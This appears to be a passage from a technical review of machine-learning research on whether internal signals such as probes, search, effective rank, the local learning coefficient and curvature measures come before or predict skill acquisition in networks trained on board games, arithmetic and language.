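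Other results in the same study are more favorable to the networks. Some new tasks depended on the whole board, such as deciding whether black or white has more discs. On that task, the pretrained transformer scored 95.6% and the untrained one 75.4%, so pretraining had taught it something useful about the board. The study's two scores also depend on how many examples the network is given. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's first score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 and its second rose from 0.62 to 0.85. The Othello test also used only openings of up to ten moves.

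Beckmann and colleagues reply that a network can tend to group states by legal moves and still have an accurate map, and that the grouping can make the map more robust. Their large taxi network supports the first claim. In its activity, about 91% of intersections are closest to their own legal-move group, yet nearly all intersections remain distinguishable. The grouping is therefore not evidence that the map is missing.

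The reply does not affect the 2025 finding, because Vafa and colleagues did not run their test on the taxi networks, and Beckmann and colleagues did not fine-tune the taxi network on new tasks. A network could encode every intersection and still generalize by group when given 100 examples of a new task, because the group is the more prominent signal. This would resemble how language models build maps from a prompt and then fail to use them.

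### How the order changes with the behavior scored

The table compares onset times in the raw measurements from Beckmann and colleagues' training run. For every curve, onset is the point at which it had covered half the distance from its value at step 50 to its final value.

| Measurement | Halfway point, between steps |
|---|---|
| Goal-direction error | 200 and 700 |
| Legal-move sets | 700 and 1,500 |
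| Intersections identified at least 50% of the time | 1,500 and 3,000 |
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 5,000 and 10,000 |
| Trips that stay on the streets | 1,500 and 10,000 |
| Detour success | 10,000 and 45,000 |

The network represented location precisely before it succeeded at detours, even by the stricter test, so a probe for location would have given advance notice of detour success. For trips that stay on the streets, the checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first. If competence means choosing a legal next turn, the network could have reached it as soon as it had the legal-move groups, thousands of steps before it could reliably tell intersections apart.

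The compression score shows that a poorly chosen measure of behavior can mislead. It passed its halfway point at step 200, before almost every internal signal did, when only 1.8% of trips stayed on the streets. The network accepted the same continuations after both routes, but many of those continuations were wrong. The score was back at zero by step 1,500 and passed the halfway point again only between steps 10,000 and 45,000.

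## Search that uses a concept before the network encodes it

The Manhattan network had to choose every turn from its own internal activity. In a system that combines a network with a separate search program, competence can come first for a simpler reason. The search can work out good moves from the rules of the game before the network has learned to recognize them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), is such a system. The clearest published case of competence coming first is in AlphaZero-style agents that play Hex.

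### Training a network to copy a search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives each possible move a probability, and the value $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead by sampling continuations. Each simulation follows a path of moves from the current position, favoring moves with a high policy probability, good results so far and few visits. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the running average for every move on the path. If the path ends the game, the search uses the result determined by the rules instead. After the simulations, the search converts its visit counts into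 move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which the system uses to choose its move.

AlphaZero learns by playing itself and adjusting the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game. Minimizing $(z-v)^2$ trains the value to predict the result, and minimizing $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ trains the policy to reproduce the search's probabilities.

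Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed a closely related method for Hex. Leaving out one refinement, their search always follows the move $a$ with the highest score

$$\frac{r(a)}{n(a)} + c_b\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n(a)}} + w\,\frac{p(a)}{n(a)+1}$$

Here $r(a)/n(a)$ is the move's average result, $n(a)$ is its number of visits, $n$ is the total number of visits and $p(a)$ is its policy probability. They set $w$ to 100 and ran 10,000 simulations per move.

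Suppose the policy gives 90% to a move A that always loses (result 0) and 2% to a move B that always wins (result 1). A starts with a large bonus from the policy, but the bonus shrinks to about 1 after 90 visits, and B then has the higher search score. B ends up with about 98% of the visits, so the system plays B while the network still gives A 90%. Training then raises the network's score for B in proportion to the gap between B's share of visits and its policy probability, $0.98 - 0.02$, so the policy shifts toward B because the search has already found that it is better.

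Anthony and colleagues started with a search that used no network and finished each simulated game with random moves. A network trained to copy its choices eventually matched it, winning 87 of 162 games without searching. The search could play at this level before the network existed, but they measured only playing strength and did not probe the network for concepts.

### Nine concepts in Hex

Lovering and colleagues probed for concepts in Hex agents that Jones had trained on a 9×9 board for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Their main agent has eight layers of 512 neurons and runs 64 simulations per move. They tested it at 21 checkpoints on nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners.

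| Group | Concepts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | The opponent can't separate these pieces |
| Edge | Edge template | The opponent can't cut this piece off from the edge |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | A run of forced moves that the defender wins (bottleneck) or the attacker wins (escape) |
| Negative | Dead cell, captured cell | Filling this empty cell gains nothing |

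For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces, then made matching boards without the concept by scattering the pattern's pieces. They trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of board apart, and subtracted the score of a probe trained on shuffled boards from its score.

They also built 100 test boards per concept to check whether the system could use the concept. For the seven positive concepts, they connected the pattern to the player's own edges and extended the opponent's chain up to the same spot, so that a wrong reply loses the game. For dead and captured cells, the system passed the test if it left them empty as it played on.

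The tests had to force a win because AlphaZero's training doesn't reward winning quickly. In one endgame where most moves kept the estimated value above 0.98, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. It also passed fewer tests when the researchers removed the threat of losing, because it often took a longer route to a win. Tests without that threat could therefore have made the agent seem to become competent later than it did.

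### The order in Hex

The system began to improve on the behavioral tests about halfway through training. Its pass rate rose earlier with search than with the policy network alone, and probe accuracy improved only after the first behavioral gains. Lovering and colleagues conclude that concepts appear to originate in the search and that the network learns them as it trains to match the search's choices.

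The network could instead have learned to encode a concept before the search used it, because its value output learns from the results of finished games.

The network also learned the board's layout late. It had to learn which cells touch because its design doesn't specify this. Its first layer has a separate set of weights for each cell, and the researchers checked whether neighboring cells had similar weights. The board's structure began to appear in these weights only after the first behavioral gains, and by the 15th of 20 checkpoints it nearly matched the real board. The search didn't need the network to learn this, because the rules that determine the winner already specify which cells are neighbors.

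Lovering and colleagues measured how often the correct move's score was more than one standard deviation above the average, and this share started to rise before the pass rates did. They call this "pre-conceptual" information, and for the bridge it became usable about 60% of the way through training. But the standard is lenient. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one move in six would meet it, or roughly ten moves on a board with 60 empty cells, so the correct move could meet it long before becoming the top choice. Lovering and colleagues checked whether the early signal came from the board's structure and found no evidence that it did.

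### Without search, or with another onset rule

The lead over the probes is less certain for the policy network alone. Lovering and colleagues do not specify whether the behavioral onsets they compare with the probes come from play with or without search. The policy network improved later than the search did, so its lead must be shorter than the search's, if it has one.

Some of the tests also require very little search. In the bridge test, the correct reply completes the winning chain, so a single simulation of that move reveals the win. A search could pass without a general concept of a bridge. But 64 simulations can't cover every move on a fairly empty 81-cell board, so the search still depends on the policy to direct it to the right area. This may explain why the system failed many of these tests early in training.

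The onset rule matters too. With 100 tests per concept, a 5% rise over the baseline could mean five more passes. If it means 5% of the starting value, an agent that starts with 20 or fewer passes needs only one more, while a probe that starts at 60% accuracy needs to gain three points, or about 15 of its 500 test boards. The order is also less clear if onset is defined by when the curves level off, because both the behavioral and probe curves did so near the end of training. As an earlier section noted, play and probe accuracy improved together when play was measured by overall strength instead of the concept tests.

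The gap for board structure is also small. Lovering and colleagues place both the first improvement in board structure and the first gains on the behavioral tests about halfway through training. With only about 20 checkpoints, it is hard to tell a short lead from no lead.

The study included no causal test. The evidence that search passes the test before the policy alone does is stronger than the probe evidence, because it compares two players on the same test and fits how training works.

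### Chess concepts and opening moves

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed a larger AlphaZero network through a million training steps. They took concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained linear probes on all 20 layers at many checkpoints. The probes used positions from a fixed set of human games, so changes in AlphaZero's own play could not affect the probes' scores.

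They also tracked how the concepts related to the network's evaluation. At each checkpoint, they fitted a formula that predicts the value output from scores for material (the total worth of each side's pieces), king safety, mobility and three other concepts. The size of each weight shows how closely the evaluation follows that concept.

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Material becomes a major part of the evaluation |
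| 25,000–60,000 | The policy shifts from nearly equal probabilities to standard opening moves |
| About 32,000 | Probe accuracy starts to rise quickly for many concepts, and the weights for king safety, threats and mobility grow |
| About 128,000 | Probe accuracy for Stockfish's total score levels off, and piece values approach the conventional ones |

Opening play changed abruptly. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy gave the four most common replies to White's king-pawn opening a combined probability of about 20%, the same as if all 20 legal moves were equally likely. By step 60,000, it gave them about 80%.

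McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed a basic grasp of material and mobility before it could recognize good openings. The timing fits this for material, but the order is unclear for the many concepts that became readable around step 32,000. If the previous probe checkpoint was at step 16,000, as the reported results suggest, those concepts could have started to become readable before or after the opening moves began to change at step 25,000.

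When the evaluation begins to use material also depends on the rule for dating it. The 2021 paper gives 16,000 steps. In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) find that material already has a statistically significant weight at 2,000 steps.

The chess study does not contradict the Hex result, because the Hex study compares a network with a system that includes search. The chess study compares two measurements of the network itself, which changed over roughly the same period. One of these, the opening preferences, is the network's policy output without search.

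Games between checkpoints provide separate evidence. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, reviewed games from the match before he saw the other results. He concluded that the earlier version lost games because it judged material poorly in complex positions.

Whether a run counts as competent also depends on the behavior tested. In a popular opening, two of four training runs gave about 90% probability to one reply by Black, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Human experts consider the two moves about equally good. If a test had accepted only one of them, half the runs would never have counted as competent.

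As in Hex, the evidence is correlational. McGrath and colleagues explain that it is difficult to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check.

### Why probes lag behind the whole system

When a procedure outside the network produces a skill and the network is trained to copy the results, probes detect the relevant concepts in the network only after the whole system has begun using them. The Sokoban agent had no separate search, and the plans encoded in its network improved as it got better at using extra thinking time.

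The size of the lag depends on the search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* found that Hex agents can trade computing power during training for computing power during play. A checkpoint given more simulations can therefore pass a test that it failed with fewer, even though its network and its probe scores on any given board stay the same. A developer who wants to know what a checkpoint can do has to test it with as much search as its users could give it.

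*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial preference give the policy little new to learn. In that case, the system with search is barely ahead of the policy alone.

The network can also limit the search. Kramnik noticed that AlphaZero learned short tactical sequences in chess before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues explain that an untrained policy spreads the search over too many moves for it to look far ahead. Over training, the policy's uncertainty about the first move fell from 4.32 bits, equivalent to 20 equally likely moves, to about 2.9 bits, or roughly seven moves. With 800 simulations, an exhaustive search could look just over two turns ahead if each turn offered 20 moves, and more than three if each offered seven. AlphaZero may therefore be unable to learn skills that require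 deeper search until its network improves.

A network can remain much weaker than the system that trained it. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero quickly learned to play strongly with search in a game that ends in a tie under perfect play, but its performance dropped considerably when it sampled moves directly from the policy. That test somewhat understates the policy's strength, because sampling sometimes picks low-probability moves.

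In other cases, the network does learn some of the lookahead. McGrath and colleagues could tell from AlphaZero's activity whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero. In positions where the engine found a single best line, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Both studies examined a fully trained network, so they don't show when the lookahead developed.

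A network may also copy only part of what the search can do. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) added a module that influenced an AlphaZero-style system only through its search, so any effect that remained without the module must have reached the network through training. The network's defensive play improved gradually over the checkpoints. Without the module, its advantage was 17.3 points on the kinds of defensive pattern used in training, but only 1.3 points on patterns with unfamiliar shapes. Testing a probe only on familiar patterns could therefore make it look as if the network had acquired the general skill when it had learned little beyond the cases it met through the search.

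## Geometric measures that change before a skill appears

A geometric measure reduces the overall shape of a network's activity, or of the loss around its current weights, to a single number that researchers can compute at any checkpoint. They don't need to name each concept in advance, as they did to probe the Hex and chess networks, or know the finished algorithm, as they did to compute restricted loss for modular addition. A change in the number shows that something inside the network is changing, but not what the network is learning.

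### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions a network's activity uses. Suppose the last layer produces 128 numbers for each input. If the activity for many inputs lies close to a plane, two numbers per input would describe it almost as well as all 128. Singular value decomposition splits the activity into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how much of the activity lies along that direction.

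*RankMe* (2022) turned this into a way to judge image networks without labeled data. The RankMe score is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after dividing them by their sum:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \qquad\qquad \text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If two directions have equal weights (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is $\ln 2$ and RankMe is 2. If four directions have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and RankMe is about 2.6 rather than 4, because one direction has most of the weight.

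Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives the largest ones more weight. In the four-direction example, this lowers the score from 2.6 to 1.3. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) computes both versions and treats them as separate measures. Scores from studies that use different versions are therefore not comparable, although the timing of their rises and falls may be.

### Collapse and recovery in small transformers

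Billa trained each network on all eight tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty, and computed RankMe from the last layer's activity on 200 examples of each task. For every task, in all six sizes of network, RankMe dropped sharply between steps 200 and 1,000 and later recovered. RankMe fell most in layers near the output. When the 7.4-million-weight network computed remainders after division, its lowest RankMe values were 10.4 in the first layer and 2.2 in the last.

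The networks learned some tasks during the collapse and others thousands of steps later. The table lists the step at which three of the networks learned each task at medium difficulty.

| Task | 405,000 weights | 7.4 million | 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Sort five digits | 1,100 | 900 | 500 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| Remainders after division | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
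| Multiply one digit by two digits | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |

Billa calls a measure a precursor if its characteristic change comes before the network acquires the task. For RankMe, that change is the lowest point of the collapse. In the smallest network, Billa compared five measures on eight hard cases, which were all the levels of addition, remainders and multiplication that the network learned. Three of the measures describe curvature or gradients. (A gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that an example calls for.)

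| Measure | What it describes | Changed before acquisition | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions the activity uses | 8 of 8 | Clean |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients, from up to 50,000 weights | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | Variety of gradients across single examples | 3 of 8 | Too late for most tasks |
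| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the solution near the current weights | No distinct event | Early peak, then steady decline |

Billa concludes that RankMe is the only reliable precursor. With three random seeds, it collapsed before the network learned the task in all 54 combinations of hard task, network size and seed.

### An early event precedes every late one

These perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The collapse happens in roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task, so it precedes any skill the network learns after that. Billa also sorted tasks into easy and hard partly by when the networks learned them, so the hard ones were almost certain to score high.

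An unrelated event would score just as well if it happened early enough. In every run, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, reached its peak at step 1,000. That was before all eight hard cases in the smallest network, the earliest of which arrived at step 1,600. Gradient effective rank scored poorly because its minimum came late, between steps 5,700 and 9,400, when the network had already learned several of the tasks. The scores of 8 of 8 and 3 of 8 therefore mainly show which event happens earlier, not which is more informative.

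The search rule also makes the collapse more likely to be recorded as coming first, because Billa looked for RankMe's lowest point only in the first 10,000 steps. Across all sizes, the networks learned 8 of the 52 hard cases after that, so in those cases the collapse had to come first.

When a network learned a "hard" task quickly, the geometric change could fail to come before the skill. Billa's figures by network size show the change coming first at a rate of 89% for the networks with 25.2 million and 85 million weights, which matches eight of nine cases in each. The exception is probably single-digit multiplication, which these networks learned by steps 900 and 500.

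The order also depends on what counts as learning. If a skill counts as learned once the log probability of the correct answer has made a quarter of its eventual rise, the collapse did not come first in any of the hard cases at any of the five sizes tested. Accuracy at that point was at most 10%, so the early gain may come largely from learning which characters can appear in an answer.

To give useful warning, a measure would need to differ between skills that are about to appear and skills that aren't. Early RankMe values separated hard tasks from easy ones in 93% of comparisons, but within each group they predicted which task would be learned first no better than chance. The smallest network's multiplication activity collapsed like the rest, but the network did not learn to multiply two two-digit numbers in 100,000 steps.

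Billa also suggests that the lowest score reflects how many dimensions a task needs. On remainders, the lowest score was about 2 at every size, which would fit the circle that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. But the networks reached this score thousands of steps before they could solve the task at medium difficulty, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, or ten directions. A score near 2 may instead mean that the network was responding to nearly every question in the same way.

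To test whether the collapse matters for later learning, Billa froze one of the smallest network's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it, so Billa does not treat the experiment as reliable causal evidence.

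### One hard task in a language model

Billa repeated the measurements on Pythia and found no gap between geometry and performance on seven standard benchmarks, which the larger models learn easily. Billa then screened seven more benchmarks for a skill that appears late and chose logical deduction, which requires several steps of reasoning to put items in order.

In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe on these prompts hit its lowest value, 7.8, at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The reported gap of about 49,000 steps runs from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy. Accuracy could have begun to rise soon after step 10,000, so the gap before the first improvement could be as short as 9,000 steps. With the 50% accuracy threshold used in the smaller experiments, the gap would be about 142,000 steps.

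The RankMe score of the smaller Pythia-410M collapsed at the same step to a similar value, 6.8, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Although the early signal was nearly the same in both models, only the larger one reached 50% accuracy.

The study is a single-author preprint. Because the difficulty levels within a task are related, Billa estimates that it contains about 48 independent cases, only 18 of which involve hard tasks. The evidence that the pattern extends to late-appearing skills in language models comes from one benchmark.

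### Phases in language-model pretraining

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) is by a different group from the Othello researchers. They used general web text instead of examples of one task, and computed the squared version of effective rank at successive checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. Effective rank fell, rose and fell again, although the training loss fell almost steadily.

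| Phase | Effective rank | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Collapses as the learning rate climbs | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly follow the frequencies of short word sequences |
| "Compression-seeking" | Falls | That match levels off, and accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

The repetitive text supports the simpler interpretation of Billa's collapse, that a network with a very low score treats most inputs alike. The third phase also fits Pythia-2.8B's results on logical deduction, where accuracy rose while RankMe slowly declined after its recovery.

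The phase associated with competence depends on the test. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout the second and third phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about the time the model's match with short word sequences stopped improving. The turn toward compression therefore coincided with the TriviaQA gain more than it preceded it. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. The phases can also repeat, as they did late in OLMo-2-7B's training, so a model may turn toward compression more than once.

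A toy model suggests why the phases are so regular. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear network to sort inputs into classes. Some classes were more common than others, and the network had fewer internal dimensions than there were classes. The network first separated the common classes, then spread its activity over more directions, and finally packed the rare classes into the directions it already used most. The compression disappeared when every class was equally common or when the network had enough dimensions. The sequence can come from uneven frequencies and a narrow network, without any particular skill forming.

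Weaker directions can still matter after effective rank falls. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia-1B's activity, SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%.

### Falling rank during grokking

A drop in rank can also coincide with generalization or follow it. In twelve-layer feed-forward networks trained on limited data, *Deep Grokking* (2024) found that the rank of the internal activity dropped as test accuracy began to rise. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) applied the entropy formula to a network's weights instead of its activity. That rank grew during memorization and kept growing until test accuracy reached 95%, then began to fall. A falling rank is therefore of little use as a warning unless researchers specify the matrix,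 the layer and the stage of training.

### The local learning coefficient

Other measures describe the loss around the current weights. The local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, estimates how complex the network's solution is by asking how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as

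$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

If a network has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with loss at most $\epsilon$ form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$. Making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight can take any value, and the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The same change in $\epsilon$ makes the strip only ten times narrower, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A lower coefficient means that more of the weights can change without raising the loss much, so the solution is simpler.

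Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimate based on a random walk that starts at the current weights $w^*$ and stays near them:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the walk, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the walk is biased toward low loss. The coefficient is low if the loss rises little during the walk.

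The estimate depends on how researchers set up the walk. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that a poorly chosen step size can let the walk move to a different solution with lower loss. The mathematics also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, but researchers apply the estimate at every checkpoint.

### Tracking or predicting

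In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient's curve flattened, then checked what else had changed.

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word tends to follow which |
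| 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, using word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the preceding word |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it |

During the last two stages, the model builds an induction circuit, which lets it continue patterns from its prompt. The researchers found a fifth stage in the curve but no matching change in behavior. Most stages coincide with new behavior, which is good evidence that the coefficient detects real changes without prior knowledge of the mechanism. This is not evidence that the coefficient predicts those changes, because the researchers smoothed the curve before looking for flat stretches, and a flat stretch can be recognized only once the curve moves again.

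During the second stage, the attention heads that would later form the induction circuit began to pass information to each other before the model's outputs or attention measurably changed. But the researchers detected this with a score for those particular heads, which they could identify because they knew which heads ended up in the circuit.

The direction of change is also ambiguous. In a second, smaller transformer that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt, the coefficient fell substantially between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over that period, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that changes in the coefficient cause changes in behavior.

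Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking by training a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. On average, the coefficient, computed from the training examples alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, while training accuracy barely moved. They interpret this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one, which agrees with the account by Varma and colleagues that training favors more efficient solutions.

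Billa cites Cullen and colleagues for the view that the coefficient tracks generalization without predicting it. They do use the word "track", but they also report that the coefficient peaks before generalization jumps. They do not test whether the timing of the peak in one run predicts when that run will generalize. A fixed value of the coefficient can't serve as a threshold either, because its final value grew in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width generalized.

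Billa's measurements don't settle the matter. According to the study's text, the coefficient peaks at about step 400 and then declines continuously, but according to a figure caption, it rises in step with accuracy on remainders. A peak at step 400 would come before all eight hard cases, as RankMe's collapse does.

### Updates that depend on their order

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a measure of curvature for its lead time. It takes two small batches of training examples, $A$ and $B$, and updates the weights on $A$ and then $B$, and separately on $B$ and then $A$. If the gradients don't change from place to place, both orders end at the same weights. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, scaled by the sizes of the updates:

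$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients and $\eta$ is the step size. Xu dated the signal's onset to the first checkpoint where the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level.

On SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into lists of actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The defect rose 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of them and gave no signal in the other. It also rose before grokking on a task that requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Xu found that the lead grows slightly faster than the time to grokking (on SCAN, as that time raised to the power 1.18) and regards this as a general law.

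A signal that always arrived at step 1,000 would produce nearly the same power law. Runs that grokked at steps 2,000 and 100,000 would have leads of 1,000 and 99,000 steps, which gives an exponent of 1.17. The SCAN signals did arrive within a narrow range, between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. Two runs that differed only in their random seed both gave the signal at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

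The measure may also raise false alarms. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that did not grok, well above the tenfold threshold that is part of the onset rule. But Xu reports that only the networks that grokked had a defect aligned with the directions in which their weights were already moving.

The interventions are better evidence that this curvature matters. On the bracket task, pushing the weights once in a direction that increased the defect moved grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. The same kind of push had no effect on modular arithmetic, and on SCAN the network did not grok within its training budget. Suppressing weight updates outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, but blocking part of every update could slow many kinds of learning.

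## Forecasting a capability from internal signals

Rank collapse and rising curvature both appeared before networks learned a skill, but they also appeared in networks that never learned it. To be useful as a warning, a signal has to distinguish the runs that will learn the skill from those that won't, early enough for someone to act on it.

### What a forecast requires

A signal that came earlier counts as a forecast only if it meets five requirements.

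- Researchers can identify it without knowing how the run ends. Restricted loss fails here, because computing it takes the key frequencies of the finished network.
- It is absent, or at least much rarer, in runs where the capability never appears.
- Its timing follows the capability's timing. Xu's curvature signal on SCAN came at the same step in two runs that grokked thousands of steps apart.
- The same rule works on new runs that played no part in choosing it.
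- It does better than cheaper information, such as the training loss, the probability that the network gives to the right answer, or the training settings.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose 10 of 20 training runs with the same settings eventually learn a skill (the numbers are invented). Two signals might indicate in advance that a run will learn it.

| Signal | Appears in runs that learn | Appears in runs that never learn | Chance of learning if it appears | Chance of learning if it doesn't |
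|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% | No such runs |
| B | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 89% | 18% |

Signal A comes before the skill every time, but someone who sees it knows no more than before. Billa's rank collapse resembles signal A.

The general rule is that a signal multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its hit rate to its false-alarm rate:

$$\frac{P(\text{skill}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{no skill}\mid\text{signal})} = \frac{P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{no skill})}\times\frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

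For signal A the ratio is 1, and for signal B it is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The forecast also depends on the starting odds. If only one run in 20 learned the skill, signal B would raise the chance from 5% to about 30%, and most of its alarms would be false. A study in which every run succeeds can't measure the false-alarm rate.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how harmful they are compared with misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of forecasting whether a model will memorize a particular passage of its training data. A miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

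### Capabilities that emerge at random

Some training runs learn a skill that others with the same settings never learn. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten runs with different random starting weights, and each run had 154 checkpoints.

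Most of their tests consisted of a single prompt with one correct next token. In the repetition task, the prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. A capability has emerged in a run if the model's top prediction is correct at the final checkpoint. The point of emergence is the first step at which the top prediction is correct:

$$t^{*} = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_{y}\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^{*}\}$$

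Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{*}$ the correct token and $p_t$ the model's probabilities at step $t$. Since checkpoints are up to 1,000 steps apart, the researchers used the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

All ten runs learned the repetition task at the two largest model sizes. At smaller sizes, some runs had not learned it by the final step, 143,000. Successful runs learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, which is easy to compute, stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next with no visible warning. A climb lasting a few hundred steps could have been missed between checkpoints.

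Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention. They ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded each attention head's pattern, which shows how much each position draws on every earlier one. Then they imposed those patterns on the failing checkpoint just before it. Imposing the 16 most influential patterns together recovered most of the missing performance. On the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

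This experiment identifies what the model lacked just before it succeeded, but it doesn't test whether any signal predicts success in advance. The researchers needed the successful checkpoint to know which patterns to impose, and a pattern that points to the right token also supplies part of the answer. The patterns changed over the same interval as the model's predictions, so these checkpoints don't show the patterns changing first. Trying the same patch on much older checkpoints would show how long the rest of the network had been ready to use them.

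Monitoring particular heads would also be difficult in practice because the important heads can change with the prompt. In the 410-million-parameter model, only about 6 of the 16 heads that mattered most for one repetition prompt also mattered for another. The point of emergence also varied between prompts for the same task.

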